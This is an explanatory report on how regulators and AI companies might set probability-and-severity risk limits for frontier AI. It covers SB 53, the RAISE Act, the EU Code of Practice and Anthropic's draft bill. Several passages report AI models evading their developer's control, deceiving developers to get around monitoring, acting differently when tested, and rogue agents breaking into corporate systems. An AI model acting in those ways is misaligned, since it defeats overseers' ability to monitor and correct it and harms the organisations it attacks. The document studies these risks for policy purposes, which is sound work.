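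This is a fixed cutoff applied to marginal risk, the risk that the system adds. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage, and the limit, *Y*, is 1 percentage point. A model that raises the chance to 20.5% passes, and one that raises it to 22% fails. The limit has to be in percentage points because relative increases are misleading. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

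Before choosing *X* and *Y*, a regulator has to decide which harms to count together. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic gas and the blast. It later set one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch with a debris risk of 60 in a million and little other risk would fail the old rule and pass the new one.

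The period matters too, since a limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The regulator also has to define "without it", because the baseline might include the company's older models or its competitors' models. If every company includes the models it expects from its rivals in the baseline, each can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

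### Reasons to set a limit and not rely on it alone

A limit on harm applies to the danger itself, while limits on a model's abilities or the computing power used to train it rely on indirect signs of danger. It can also put different dangers in the same unit, so a company can spend its safety budget consistently. Setting the limit before estimating the risk makes it harder to call whatever risk the model poses acceptable.

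The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Researchers have little data from past incidents and a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. A firm limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, which the uncertainty makes easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor could estimate how much the model helps with acquiring a weapon and another how much it helps with releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the total.

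They conclude that risk limits should "inform, but not determine" decisions. Companies would rely mainly on capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, and would use risk limits to help set them. Exceeding a risk limit could also oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. It would then lead to further inquiry, much as the EPA considers tighter limits on a factory when the remaining cancer risk is above 1 in 1 million.

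Companies have since published many more thresholds, but few include probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the thresholds that leading developers use for cyberattacks. Most depended on words such as "meaningful" or "significant" and generally lacked explicit probabilities. The developer xAI defined a catastrophic event as one with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which supplies the template's *X* but not its *Y*.

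### Limits borrowed from aircraft, reactors and the atomic bomb

The FAA's limit for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely is 1 in 1 billion per flight hour. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

No manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long, but engineers can calculate small probabilities from larger ones. Suppose a plane has three independent control systems, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and it crashes only if all three fail in the same hour:

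(1/1,000)³ = 1/1,000,000,000

Each system's failure rate is easy to measure, but the calculation doesn't hold if one cause can disable all three systems. Three copies of the same program will make the same mistake when they receive the same input, so for software, aviation relies on a standard called DO-178, under which developers document and test their work at every stage. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial crash has ever been attributed to a failure in software certified this way.

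That record is less informative about software that works as its designers intended and still causes a disaster. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software pushed the nose down as designed, in response to faulty sensor readings. This problem is harder for AI developers, because nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line. It comes from an enormous set of learned numbers that inspectors cannot check against a specification.

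Britain's nuclear regulator uses HSE's upper and lower limits for a member of the public's yearly risk of death, which are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million. These limits protect individuals, and only some people live near a reactor, whereas a popular AI model can affect people everywhere. If all 8 billion people faced a risk at the upper limit, 800,000 would die each year, compared with 8,000 at the lower limit.

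AI would therefore need a societal limit as well, but limits in other industries vary too widely to offer much guidance on where to set it. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested using the first atomic test as a model for assessing the risk of AI. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), uses the term "Compton constant" for the probability that people lose control of advanced AI. Tegmark argued that companies should have to calculate this probability before building such a system. The term refers to Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, whose colleagues had considered whether a nuclear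 explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

The figure associated with Compton comes from his interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, published in 1959. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in one million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. Some later accounts give the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the original calculations, rejected the story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976. He wrote that there had never been such a probability, because igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible".

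A 1946 technical report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller supports Bethe's description of the method. It compares the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy it would lose, and finds that the losses would be greater. The episode is a good precedent for demanding a calculation before taking an enormous risk, but it is a poor source for a probability because the calculation produces a margin of safety instead.

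The bomb's designers could use well-tested physics, but AI has no equivalent. Engels and colleagues had weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones in four games and extrapolated from the results. When the stronger system was 400 rating points ahead, the estimated success rate of oversight was about 52% in a debating game and between 9% and 14% in the other three. Tegmark put the Compton constant at about 90%, but success rates in games are weak evidence for a figure about control of the real world.

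### What three later proposals ask for

SaferAI, the non-profit behind the framework by Campos and colleagues, wants developers to commit to a maximum level of risk and then translate it into measurable indicators. One indicator measures how dangerous the model is, for example by its score on a hacking test, and another measures how well the safeguards work. Setting any two of the permitted risk, the level of danger and the strength of the safeguards determines the third.

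Suppose, for example, that 20 criminal groups a year try to use a model to attack a power grid, and each group that gets its help has a 5% chance of success. Without safeguards, the expected number of successful attacks is one a year. To reduce that to 0.1 a year, the safeguards have to stop 90% of the groups from getting help. If a better model raises the chance of success to 20%, they have to stop 97.5%. The company can test the model and the safeguards, but it cannot count the groups. If there are 200 instead of 20, the safeguards on the better model have to stop 99.75%.

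Campos and colleagues prefer to define the permitted risk as probability multiplied by severity, but their example instead sets a maximum chance of a given loss. These rules can give different results. A 10% chance of losing $1 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing $100 billion both have an expected loss of $100 million, so a limit on expected loss would permit both or rule out both. A rule that allows at most a 1% chance of losing $1 billion or more would rule out only the first.

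For harms that are hard to price, they also give an illustrative limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This limit is lenient, because over ten years it would allow a 65% chance of at least one such attack.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, state most of their limits in words, not numbers. They consider the risk from weapons of mass destruction intolerable if a model is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as technical manuals. They define "substantial" only as more than detectable, so two assessors could easily disagree. They accept this kind of imprecision and call for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. For models that anyone can download and modify, for instance,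 they suggest setting the threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert.

Suppose the limit is a 10-point rise in the share of laboratory tasks that novices complete, and a trial finds a rise of 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 11. The model passes if the average is compared with the limit, but fails if the upper end of the interval is used instead. Raman and colleagues say that a larger trial should follow when the interval includes the limit, as it does here. They also warn against using existing models as the baseline, because if each new model may be 10% riskier than the last, the risk more than doubles in eight releases.

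Levy and Perl's proposal is the closest to a true fixed cutoff. A public authority chooses a maximum failure rate and the range of conditions it covers. The developer then has to show statistically that the system's failure rate is below that maximum. Their worked example is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, with a limit, taken from aviation, of 1 in 1 billion per hour of operation.

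The test starts with images of pedestrians that the system recognises. A program makes many slightly altered copies of each image, adding glare or lens scratches, and records the system's confidence score for its most plausible wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the program uses the curve to calculate the chance of a mistake. It then averages the results across images and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes only if the total is within the limit.

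Mantel and Bryan used a bell curve in a similar way for carcinogens, and both methods depend on the far end of the curve, where nobody has any observations. Language model scores often do not follow a bell curve, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee then no longer holds. The estimates can still be close. In one check with typing errors, the method estimated a model's reliability at 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for judging a failure rate of about 5%, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of 1 in 1 billion.

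All these proposals call for public authorities, not developers, to make the final decision on how much risk is acceptable. According to Levy and Perl, no major jurisdiction has yet set a figure.

### How many clean trials are enough

For frequent, minor failures, there is a simpler test that needs no bell curve. It works like Mantel and Bryan's calculation for 100 tumour-free mice. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with *n* clean, independent trials satisfies:

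(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies the rule to a chatbot that 1.2 billion people each use once a week.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures each week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,200 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | about 1 |

A failure rate of one in a million sounds strict, but it still allows 1,200 failures a week. Whether that matters depends on what counts as a failure. Telling 1,200 offensive jokes a week may be tolerable, but giving usable instructions for making a nerve agent even once could be unacceptable.

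Three million trials are practical when a program can mark the answers. If an expert needs a minute to mark each one, marking takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. The upper bound is 1 in a million only if no trial fails, and a single failure raises it to about 1.6 in a million.

Levy and Perl's margin for sampling error demands far more. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1 billion with 99% confidence, even when every image in the sample has an estimated failure rate of zero, the number of images has to be at least:

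*n* = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

Testing based on the inequality would take about 73,000 years at a million images a second. Counting failures directly would require 4.6 billion trials without a failure, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

As with Justice Stevens's glass of water, the chance of harm per event differs from the chance over a period of time. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If each image had an independent 1 in 1 billion chance of a dangerous mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake in an hour would be about 1 in 9,300.

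More fundamentally, the trials have to resemble real use. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. A million tests with the same wording therefore show little about how a model responds to other wordings. Attackers, unlike ordinary users, also keep rephrasing a request until something works, and the braking test deliberately leaves them out. If a model can tell when it is being tested, as Raman and colleagues warn, its good test results may not carry over to real use at all.

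### Estimates of catastrophe

Nobody can run three million trials of a catastrophe, and the historical record is almost useless as a substitute. Four years without an AI catastrophe amount to four trials, which at 95% confidence rule out only a constant yearly risk above 53%.

That leaves expert opinion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a prediction tournament on threats to humanity and reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The tournament compared the forecasts of AI specialists with those of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary political and economic events. The table gives the median answers.

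| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups closer to agreement. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a higher figure, a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". He did not specify a date or a harm, so his estimate may include outcomes that the tournament excluded, such as a permanent dictatorship.

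Whether AI as a whole would meet the British nuclear limits depends on which of the tournament's estimates the regulator uses. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability that it happens. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year, well above the limit of 1 in 10,000. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is below the limit but still about 50 times the level considered broadly acceptable.

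Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that governments should not use such figures. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argue that a credible probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and that human extinction caused by AI has neither. A forecaster's success with elections does not prove that they can predict extremely rare events.

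Waiting for the outcome would hardly help to decide which group was right. The experts gave humanity a 97% chance of surviving to 2100 and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

This is a strong objection to any rule that makes a release depend on whether the estimated chance of extinction is 0.3% or 3%. It is a weaker reason to leave probability out altogether, because a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes down a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that would help across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. That works for precautions that require little sacrifice, but it gives little guidance on those that require a lot, such as halting a release.

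In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, point out that nuclear and defence systems already have demanding risk thresholds, which took decades to establish. They accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of replacing established methods with vaguer ones, and of using speculative dangers and talk of an arms race to justify lower standards, especially for military AI.

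Their case is convincing wherever AI becomes part of a system that already has a standard. For example, a reactor's control system should not get a weaker limit because it contains a language model. Their case is less conclusive for a general chatbot that might help a terrorist, because no existing standard covers that risk. Their warning about who sets the limit is still sound, since a developer that chooses both its own limit and how to estimate the risk can pass almost any test.

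### Building an estimate from smaller parts

The nuclear industry also had to estimate the risk of disasters that had not happened. In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study divided an accident into a sequence of smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to compare two ways of doing the same for AI.

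One method starts with scenarios, such as a criminal group that breaks into a company and demands a ransom. Analysts estimate how often attackers try, the chance that they complete each step and the damage if they succeed. They first do this for attacks without AI, using historical data. Experts then use a model's results on hacking tests to judge how much the model would change each estimate. Because the experts give ranges, a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly damage.

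The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to those it influences. For example, an arrow might run from the quality of AI-written phishing emails to the share of employees they deceive. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it, so new evidence about one variable updates the probabilities of the others.

These connections can change the answer dramatically. Suppose an attack has four steps and an AI model has a 50% chance of managing each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is:

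0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

But a model that is good at one step is probably good at the others. Suppose it is equally likely to be a strong hacker, with a 90% chance at every step, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. Its average chance at each step is still 50%, but the chance of completing the attack becomes:

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%

Jackson and colleagues note in a workshop paper that most current models assume variables are independent, although this is rarely justified. Including the connections between variables requires much more information, since five variables form 10 pairs and ten form 45. In a Bayesian network, a variable with five influences, each of which can be low, medium or high, needs probabilities for 243 combinations. Experts have to guess many of these probabilities, so a more detailed model can be less reliable than a simple one.

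Standard Bayesian networks also cannot represent feedback, such as defenders who respond to an attack and attackers who then change tactics. Some researchers save time by asking language models to stand in for the experts. The models' answers can resemble those of human experts, but this method relies partly on AI to judge the danger of AI.

The most serious problem is validation. Insurers can compare a model of flood damage with actual floods, but there are no outcomes to compare with a model of AI catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as testing whether the conclusions hold under small changes in the assumptions, or building several models and seeing where their results agree. Two models may give different estimates of the expected damage but the same result for which safeguard would reduce it most. That is enough to decide where to spend money, but not to show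 that the total risk is below a limit.

Most risk models also cover only a few scenarios, so many of the workshop's participants saw their results as lower bounds on the total risk. This makes the results more useful for stopping a release than for approving one. Suppose the limit is a 1% yearly chance of a given harm. If sound estimates for three scenarios that don't overlap add up to at least 2%, the AI model fails regardless of what was left out. A total of 0.5% would not show that it passes, because the omitted scenarios could push the risk over the limit.

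## AI laws that count deaths and dollars but leave probability to judgement

Legislators have largely avoided estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers harms that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It gives no figure for how likely the harm must be, so developers decide that first, and a judge may have to decide it later. New York has since adopted much the same wording, and Anthropic used the same harm thresholds in a federal bill it drafted in 2026.

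### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which it calls frontier models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's creation, storage, use or release of such a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, in one of three ways:

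- The model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if the harm is large enough and would come about by one of the three routes. A model that escapes its developer's control without endangering many people or much property is therefore not a catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the size of the harm and the three routes as if any one were enough.

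The law doesn't define its limiting words, so a judge would have to rely on their ordinary meaning and on other areas of law. A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer could anticipate it. This excludes dangers nobody could have expected, but an unlikely danger can still be foreseeable. A developer that knows its model can design toxins can foresee a poisoning, even if it thinks one is unlikely.

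The word "material", meaning large enough to matter, is the closest the definition comes to a minimum probability. In securities cases, judges follow *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that whether a possible event is material to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Under that test, a larger disaster would be material at a lower probability. But the test concerns what investors would want to know, and a judge applying SB 53 need not follow it.

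To "materially contribute" to a harm, a model must play more than a trivial part in causing it, but it doesn't have to be the only cause.

The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This makes it partly a test of marginal risk, with a baseline that deliberately leaves out other foundation models. A developer can cite a chemistry textbook as an existing source of the information, but not a rival's chatbot.

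By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definition of a frontier model. Its review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the two harm thresholds will stay the same until legislators change them, although inflation will gradually reduce the real value of $1 billion. Researchers have already borrowed the figures. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper explains that he and his co-authors used them to define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack because some AI laws use them. Regulators similarly borrowed the 1 in 1 million cancer limit from one another.

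### Penalties without a power to block

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but it does not let any official stop a release. In the framework, the developer must explain which capabilities it considers dangerous and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

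Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

A company can therefore face a penalty for a release that breaks its own published commitments. But it can weaken those commitments, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. For the smallest company subject to these duties, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue, so bad publicity may well be a stronger deterrent.

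### A 1 in 10,000 chance of 200 deaths

Suppose a developer estimates that its new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a chemical attack that kills 200 people. The model is large enough to count as a frontier model, and its advice on making the weapon is not available from any other kind of source.

The attack would meet several of SB 53's conditions, since it would kill more than 50 people in a single incident and a chemical attack is one of the law's three routes. Whether it would kill 200 people or 200,000 matters only if a judge considers the size of the harm in deciding whether the risk is material.

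The risk is also foreseeable, since the developer has foreseen it. It is harder to decide whether 1 in 10,000 is material, and other standards suggest different answers. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. Across 340 million Americans, that is a yearly risk of about 1 in 17 billion per person, far below the 1 in 1 million that HSE treats as broadly acceptable. But HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year, only twice the model's risk. Below that limit, HSE would still expect the operator to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

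The definition doesn't specify a period either. An annual attack risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 1,000 over ten years. If 20 models each carry that annual risk independently, the chance that at least one contributes to an attack in a given year is about 1 in 500. Under SB 53, each developer assesses its own models, so nobody has to calculate the combined risk.

A judge would also have to decide what the model contributed. Suppose the chance of the attack would be 1 in 12,500 a year without the model:

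1/10,000 − 1/12,500 = 1/50,000

If using the model's advice counts as a material contribution, the risk to consider is 1 in 10,000. Four out of five attacks that used the advice would have happened anyway, so if only the additional attacks count, the risk is 1 in 50,000.

These questions could reach a court if the developer announced that its model posed no catastrophic risk and the attorney general sued it for making a false statement. Even if the judge thought 1 in 10,000 was material, the developer would have a defence if the statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. That defence would be hard to defeat while no court or official has said what "material" means. In the benzene case, Justice Stevens at least gave an example at each end of the range.

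### 49 deaths and many small incidents

A threshold based on a fixed size of harm can exclude a risk with much greater expected harm than one it includes. Each harm in the table occurs in one of the three ways the law specifies and involves no serious injuries and little property damage.

| Yearly risk from the model | Expected deaths a year | Large enough for SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 chance of one incident with 200 deaths | 0.02 | Yes |
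| 1 in 10 chance of one incident with 49 deaths | 4.9 | No |
| 500 separate incidents with one death each | 500 | No |

The second row is less of a problem in practice than it appears. Serious injuries count as much as deaths, and an incident that kills 49 people will usually injure at least two more. A developer also cannot know in advance that an attack would kill exactly 49 people. An attack that could plausibly kill 49 could probably kill 60, and the developer would have to assess that possibility.

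The third row is a more serious gap, because a run of small harms doesn't make a large one likely. The gap is partly deliberate, since SB 53 was written for catastrophes and a family can still sue over a single death under ordinary law. But lawsuits come after the harm, while SB 53 requires a plan beforehand. There should also be a plan for a model that kills 500 people one at a time.

Whether losses reach the law's $1 billion threshold can depend on what counts as one incident, a term the law also leaves undefined. Suppose AI agents that no human supervises steal $400 each from 5 million people over two months. The $2 billion total is twice the threshold if the whole campaign counts as one incident, but the thefts fall far below it if each counts separately.

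The same uncertainty affects real breaches. Harvard Gazette reports that in 2026 rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems. Together, such breaches could cause more than $1 billion in damage without any single incident reaching the cutoff. They are still useful evidence, because a developer whose agents have already broken into other organisations' systems can hardly call a larger cyberattack unforeseeable. SB 53 also requires developers to report one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

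The harm thresholds work better for reporting incidents than for assessing risks, because investigators can count the dead and estimate the damage after an incident. A developer has to predict both before a release, with little guidance from the word "material".

### New York's abandoned ban

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. If the harm came through another person's actions, the developer was responsible only if, among other conditions, those actions were a foreseeable and "probable consequence" of its own. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this narrower than California's standard.

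Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version, completed in March 2026, drops the ban and closely follows SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The change removed the part of the law that could have stopped a release, although it also lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to just over 50. It also replaced "unreasonable" with "material", which concerns the size of a risk. The word "unreasonable" allows a judge to consider the benefits of a model and the cost of making it safer, much as Justice Powell wanted OSHA to do. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, removing the risk from the model with 0.02 expected deaths a year is worth $200,000 a year. A developer that refused to pay $50,000 a year for an effective safeguard would be acting unreasonably, even if the risk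 was too small to justify banning the model.

Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315. In August 2026, the advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with "frontier safety framework statutes", which regulate how developers plan for and manage risk. It also reported that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". If so, the federal government was blocking releases without a written test, while the written laws in California and New York did not block them.

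### Europe's self-set limits

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". They can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025. The code does not specify how probable or how large the harm must be. In a sample framework for developers, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes systemic risks as those that "could reasonably foreseeably cause large-scale harm", for example to public health or safety.

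A developer that signs the Code starts by identifying risks in two ways (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It compiles its own list through a structured process, and it considers four risks that every signatory must consider: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

For each risk, the developer then decides what level it will accept. It usually defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and may add estimates of probability. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. The developer has to justify its tiers. It also has to leave a safety margin, because testers may have missed an ability, the model may improve later, or users may find a way around the safeguards. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

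Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous if it enables novices to complete 60% of the steps in making a toxin. In tests, novices using the model complete 45%. The model passes with a margin of 10 percentage points, because 55% is below the limit, but fails with a margin of 20, because 65% is above it. The Code sets neither the limit nor the margin, so two careful developers could reach opposite decisions about identical models.

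A developer can also fill in every part of a framework without making its model safe. In November 2025, METR (2025) published a new version of its sample framework, based on the final Code and SB 53, with a section on risk tiers. METR said it did not believe this framework "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, doesn't have to accept a developer's judgement. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding documents, evaluating models itself and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require better safeguards. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

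The EU can therefore stop a release, but it has no numerical threshold for deciding when to do so. If a developer called a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 200 deaths acceptable, neither the developer nor the AI Office could cite an official limit to support its position. To reject the model, the AI Office would have to show that the developer's reasoning was inadequate or that the danger was serious.

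### Anthropic's draft and the word "imminent"

On 16 October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill, which the news site Politico had obtained. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable and imminent" danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

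Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers and their models. The developers could pay them, but not on terms that depended on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but neither it nor any other federal agency could suspend a model on its own.

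The new word, "imminent", could make this power very hard to use. In June, Anthropic (2026) had recommended that federal law define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, as a "foreseeable and material risk". A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance might be material, but it would be hard to call imminent. Even a model with a 10% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe has only about a 1 in 500 chance of causing one in any given week. If "imminent" means likely to happen very soon, a judge might have to leave that model on the market.

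A judge could instead treat a danger as imminent if it would begin as soon as the model was released. That interpretation suits AI better, because a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The bill would work better if it stated which meaning applies.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in restricting the government's power. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export controls forced the company to halt access to two of its models on 12 June, and that it restored access on 1 July. Under the draft, an agency would need a judge's approval to order such a halt. Developers have good reason to want protection from officials who act on unstated criteria, and this requirement would provide it. But a government could accept the need for a judge's approval without accepting such a demanding test.

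Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The FRONTIER Act would also let the government halt the release of dangerous models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would combine a similar power with a duty of care for AI companies. Both Anthropic's draft and the Senate draft would override some state laws.

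Anthropic has since changed its position. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would let the government block models judged unsafe and require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

None of these proposals had become law by early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors was rewriting it, possibly without the other's support. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has opposed anything that could hinder the industry.

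### A common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy document from November, proposes that the government classify AI models by how dangerous they are. Federal agencies and national laboratories would have six months to publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models, to check that the safeguards match the level. The document has no legal force and does not mention a power to stop a release.

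Its models are the biosafety levels for laboratories and the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities. The department uses three main categories, depending on whether an accident could have serious consequences beyond the site, across it or only close by. Officials assign them largely by how much radioactive material a facility holds, so they don't need to estimate the probability of an accident first.

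An AI hazard scale could work the same way. The model that might contribute to 200 deaths would be rated on its ability to help make a chemical weapon, whether the chance of an attack was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1 million. Better safeguards would lower the risk but not the hazard level. This would fix one weakness of SB 53, which lets developers choose their own definitions of a dangerous capability.

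Officials would still have to decide which abilities belong at each level and how much protection is enough, and both decisions involve judging how much risk is acceptable. The hazard would also be harder to measure than at a nuclear facility, where inspectors can weigh the plutonium and the amount does not grow in storage. A model's abilities can increase after release, when users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools, so examiners would have to keep checking whether it still belonged at the same level.

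## Release decisions at AI companies: capability thresholds and judgement

AI companies already rate their own models by capability, much as examiners would under a government hazard scale. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish capability thresholds and decide for themselves whether a new model has reached one. Three of their decisions in 2026 show how much the result depends on who interprets the thresholds.

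### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold consists of a described ability, tests for it, and the safeguards a company must have once a model has that ability. Anthropic built its first policy on what it calls if-then commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives the example of a model that knows enough biology to help somebody create a dangerous weapon. If a model reached that level, the company was supposed to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft.

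A company can apply a capability threshold, like a hazard scale, without estimating the probability of an attack, but choosing the threshold still involves a judgement about how much risk is tolerable.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was being written, but OpenAI still used the existing capability levels when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Like California's SB 53, it specifies the size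 of the harm but not its probability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, gives examples such as threats to human existence, and deals with SB 53's definition in separate documents. The table shows which parts of the two companies' rules are fairly specific and which need judgement.

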